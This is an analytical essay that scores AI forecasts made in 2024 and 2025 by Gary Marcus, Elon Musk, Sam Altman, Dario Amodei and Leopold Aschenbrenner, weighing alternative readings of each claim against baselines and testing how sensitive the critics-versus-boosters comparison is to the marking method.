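Musk made his forecast on 8 April 2024 in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Elon Musk*, 2024). *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". BusinessLIVE (2024) has a second version from the same conversation, in which Musk defined AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "probably next year, within two years". The second version allows a few more months, but the extra time doesn't help him, because AI still couldn't do the ordinary work of Epoch AI's staff to an acceptable standard in November 2026.

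Chatbots could already answer more questions on more subjects than any one person when Musk spoke, and he plainly meant something new. Reading his prediction as a claim about breadth of knowledge therefore gets a weight of 0.1 and a baseline at the ceiling. *2025 in AI predictions* reaches a similar verdict, "Mostly false", because the models' abilities are so uneven. It also quotes Musk saying in 2025 that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, the next year "for sure". That is a separate claim and doesn't affect the score of the earlier one.

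In a blog post that eWeek dates to 6 January 2025, Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year, with a real effect on what businesses produce. Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025) reproduces the passage. The word "may" affects p but not s. If it affected both, the hedge would count twice, and a claim that something *may* happen would be true whatever happened.

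The word "first" suggests that a few agents in one occupation would be enough to fulfill the prediction. Programming meets that standard. By October 2025, AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebases, according to Redwood Research. Newport argues that the prediction failed, but makes an exception for coding agents. He treats Claude Code as an achievement of earlier years, although Anthropic first released it in February 2025.

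"Join the workforce" could also mean that companies would give agents whole jobs, as they would a new employee. Newport understood it this way, and found no equivalent of the coding agents in other kinds of work. Cybernetic Forests' *What I Read About AI in 2025* (2025), a critic's review written with a few weeks of the year left, called Altman's prediction unlikely to come true. Weighting the two readings equally gives a truth credit of 0.5. Marcus's claim that agents would be unreliable can still get full credit, since companies can use an unreliable agent if people review its work.

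In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", meaning a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and check whether its design was secure, so evidence that people still steer AI's coding work doesn't count against this prediction.

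Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but his phrase "the world" suggests the whole industry, and that reading gets half the weight. He was far off on it. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* puts the share of AI-written code at about 25% for Google in late 2024 and 30% for Microsoft in mid-2025. Redwood Research's more charitable reading covers only Anthropic's merged code, and it fails too, because the share was about 50% after seven months. If all useful code counts, including scripts run only once, Anthropic may have been near 90%. That loose reading passes if marked generously, and it has a weight of 0.1.

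In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had said AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. If the prediction is read as being about Anthropic's merged code, the milestone therefore came about 7 to 10.5 months after the prediction, compared with an inferred median of 4.5 months. The timing error is between 0.44 and 0.85.

Aschenbrenner's claim of June 2024 can't be settled yet. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, defines AGI in several ways, including as a model that does the work of an AI researcher or engineer and as systems that automate basically all remote jobs. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins, but the essay projects "through the end of 2027", so the fair deadline is 31 December 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks,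 though they were improving quickly.

### The scores

In the table, each reading comes with its weight, its baseline and the result.

| Claim | Readings | Main evidence | s | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | No system matches people at most intellectual work (1.0; 0.95; true) | Agents failed many tasks of a few hours | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Marcus: no system solves more than four of the ten tasks in 2025 | As worded (1.0; 0.90; true) | Perhaps one task solved | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.08 |
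| Marcus: possibly no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025 | No release hailed as a huge leap (0.6; 0.50; true). No huge leap over GPT-4 (0.4; 0.30; false) | Reception of GPT-5; benchmark gains | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Marcus: neurosymbolic AI much more prominent in 2025 | Openly neurosymbolic work (0.7; 0.30; false). Any hybrid with programs (0.3; 0.90; true) | "Starting to rise"; coding agents | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.48 | −0.39 |
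| Musk: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Better than anyone at intellectual work (0.9; 0.05; false). Broader knowledge than anyone (0.1; 0.95; true) | Agents failed ordinary office work | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | −1.14 |
| Altman: first agents may join the workforce in 2025 | First agents in any occupation (0.5; 0.75; true). Agents in whole jobs (0.5; 0.10; false) | Coding agents; failures elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.425 | −0.01 |
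| Amodei: AI writing 90% of code by September 2025 | Whole industry (0.5; 0.05; false). Anthropic's merged code (0.4; 0.25; false). All useful code at Anthropic (0.1; 0.60; true) | About 50% of merged code in October | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.185 | −0.92 |
| Aschenbrenner: AGI by the end of 2027 | A model that can do an AI researcher's work (1.0; 0.15; open) | Deadline not reached | Open | 0.65 | 0.15 | Open: +2.12 if true, −1.28 if false |

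The critics' four claims average −0.08, and the boosters' three settled claims average −0.69. On truth credit alone, the critics lead 0.73 to 0.23, but much of that lead comes from two predictions that almost anybody would have made. Marcus gains only 0.08 points from those two together, and he loses points on neurosymbolic AI, the one claim where he went clearly beyond the consensus.

Musk and Amodei lose heavily because they were fairly confident of things that informed people doubted. Altman loses almost nothing because he committed to little by saying "may". A Redwood Research author estimates having won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, which provides a rough check on his score because a bit is the same unit as a point here. Without credit for the loose reading, Amodei would lose 1.22 points under the formula.

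### How the predictors and others kept score

Marcus counted 16 hits among his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025, or 94%. If "high confidence" means 95%, he was well calibrated. But the count leaves out the eight predictions he was less sure of, including those on neurosymbolic AI and a GPT-5-level model. Only about half of the 17 concern what AI can do. Others were that copyright lawsuits would continue and that the United States would still have little regulation of generative AI.

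If informed people would have given each of the 17 predictions a 90% chance, they would have expected about 15 hits. At 95% confidence, Marcus would then gain 0.08 points for each of his 16 hits and lose a full point for the miss, for a total of about a quarter of a point.

Amodei marked himself more generously. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research notes that journalists repeated the first statement, and that Amodei never clearly corrected it.

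An outside review of Aschenbrenner's essay in mid-2026, two years after it appeared, rated three of eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, and AGI by 2027 was among the open ones. Counting only the predictions rated on track or wrong gives a score of three out of four, but this isn't comparable to Marcus's 16 out of 17. A prediction that is on track may still turn out false, and one of the three was about investment, not capability. The essay's predictions also covered several years and were often far from the consensus when it appeared, while Marcus mostly predicted that little would change over twelve months.

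### Reversing each claim

Reversing a claim turns s, p and q into 1 − s, 1 − p and 1 − q. This only swaps the two halves of the formula, so the score doesn't change. Any unfairness must therefore come from the marker's judgement. Markers can check for it by asking whether they would read the evidence the same way if the other side had made the opposite claim.

Musk's forecast and Marcus's "no AGI" are nearly opposites, but the check shows that they were scored inconsistently. Musk got a tenth of the weight for a loose reading that requires only broad knowledge, while Marcus lost nothing for the matching loose definition of AGI. Marcus's warning about weakened definitions is a reason for the difference, but a booster might not accept it. Treating the two alike lowers Marcus's truth credit to 0.9, his baseline to 0.86, and his score from 0 to −0.02.

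A booster who had predicted that a GPT-5-level model *would* arrive could cite the year's benchmark gains and get 0.4, which seems right. Any marker would give zero to the reverse of the Marcus–Brundage claim, that one system would solve at least five tasks. A critic who had said that agents would *not* join the workforce would get only 0.5, because the coding agents count as evidence whichever side cites them. That score may seem low to someone who remembers ChatGPT Agent struggling with a drop-down menu.

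The table gives neither Marcus nor Amodei truth credit for late progress toward what he predicted, though the reversals show that such leniency is tempting. If Marcus's prediction about neurosymbolic AI earned credit because the field was "starting to rise", Amodei's would deserve credit too, since AI was writing half of Anthropic's merged code by October and nearly all of it by January. A critic who said in September 2025 that AI wasn't writing 90% of the industry's code would have been right, even if that changed soon afterward.

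Marcus later predicted the opposite of Aschenbrenner's claim, that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. Marking Aschenbrenner wrong today would mean marking Marcus right a year early, so both predictions stay open.

### Matching difficulty and horizon

The two sides' claims differ greatly in difficulty. Two of Marcus's have baselines of 90% or more, while three of the boosters' have baselines below 20%. All of Marcus's claims ran for one year, while Amodei's ran for six months, Musk's for 21 months and Aschenbrenner's for three and a half years.

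The two most closely matched claims are Marcus's about a GPT-5-level model and Altman's about agents. They were published within about a week of each other, were equally hedged, looked one year ahead and had baselines of 42% and 42.5%. Their scores are effectively tied at −0.02 and −0.01. Including every settled claim with a baseline between 40% and 60% adds the neurosymbolic AI claim to the critics' side. The critics then average −0.21 against Altman's −0.01, which puts the boosters ahead. One claim against two is weak evidence for preferring the boosters, but it shows that the critics' lead doesn't come from claims of similar difficulty.

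Marcus and Musk can also be compared on a single question, because they disagreed about whether AI would surpass people by the end of 2025. If Marcus gave Musk's forecast a 5% chance, he clearly beats Musk, by 1.12 points, and the comparison needs no baseline. But somebody who just repeated the baseline of 14% would have beaten Musk by 1.14 points, so the result shows that Musk did badly, not that Marcus forecast better than other people. Marcus also answered almost nine months after Musk, with more evidence.

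### Changing the weights

A marker can test how much the choice of readings matters by putting all of each claim's weight on one reading at a time. Five of the seven settled claims have more than one reading, which makes 48 combinations. The critics still score higher than the boosters in 46 of them.

The boosters win the other two by a few hundredths of a point. Both wins require the loosest reading for Musk and Amodei and the strict reading of neurosymbolic AI for Marcus. Oddly, they also require the strict reading for Altman. He gave the outcome only a 40% chance. Most informed people expected it on the loose reading, so he earns less credit for being right there than for being suitably doubtful on the strict reading.

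The next table makes larger changes to the method. All figures are averages per claim.

| Way of marking | Critics | Boosters | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth credit only | 0.73 | 0.23 | Critics |
| Score against the baseline, as above | −0.08 | −0.69 | Critics |
| The same, with 90% confidence for every claim | −0.46 | −1.91 | Critics |
| Only claims with baselines of 40% to 60% | −0.21 | −0.01 | Boosters |
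| Aschenbrenner's claim added and counted as true | −0.08 | +0.01 | Boosters |
| Aschenbrenner's claim added and counted as false | −0.08 | −0.84 | Critics |

Giving everyone the same confidence doesn't change the order, so cautious wording alone doesn't explain the critics' lead. Aschenbrenner's open claim could still change the order. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, his gain of 2.12 points will outweigh the other three boosters' combined losses. A truth credit of about 0.89 would be enough to bring the sides level. Anyone who declares the critics the winners in December 2026 is leaving out this claim, the boosters' boldest long-range one, because its deadline hasn't come.

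### Why these eight claims can't rank the camps

These claims are not a random sample. Musk's and Amodei's forecasts are famous partly because they looked wild at the time and then failed. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the forecasts it checked for 2025 overestimated AI, but warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. It also includes an underestimate. In 2023, Jessica Taylor expected language models to keep failing a certain kind of simple word puzzle, and she later marked this false because reasoning models had improved faster than she expected.

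Replacing one prediction shows how much the selection matters. Situational Awareness also suggested in June 2024 that models might learn to think at length about hard problems after "relatively small" changes, perhaps with a little reinforcement learning. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model of this sort. If Aschenbrenner was 60% sure and informed people would have said 40%, the claim would earn him 0.58 points. Using it instead of Musk's prediction would raise the boosters' average from −0.69 to −0.11, close to the critics' −0.08.

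Choosing which claim to mark can also give a misleading picture of a single speaker. In the interview where he made the prediction about 90% of code, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. That prediction has a probability and a rough date, so it is better formed than the widely quoted one. It comes due between 2027 and 2029.

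The people on the two sides aren't comparable either. One man made all four of the critics' claims, so they may not represent symbolic critics in general. Musk, Altman and Amodei run companies that sell AI, and Morris points out that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell. A researcher who believed in scaling but had nothing to sell might have made more careful claims.

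The eight results also aren't really independent, because the claims by Musk and Aschenbrenner, and Marcus's claims about AGI and the ten tasks, all depend heavily on how quickly AI becomes general. Even if the seven settled claims were an independent random sample, the 0.6-point gap between the sides would have a margin of error of about 1.3. If both sides' scores varied as much as these boosters' scores do, cutting the margin to 0.2 would take around 70 independent claims from each side.
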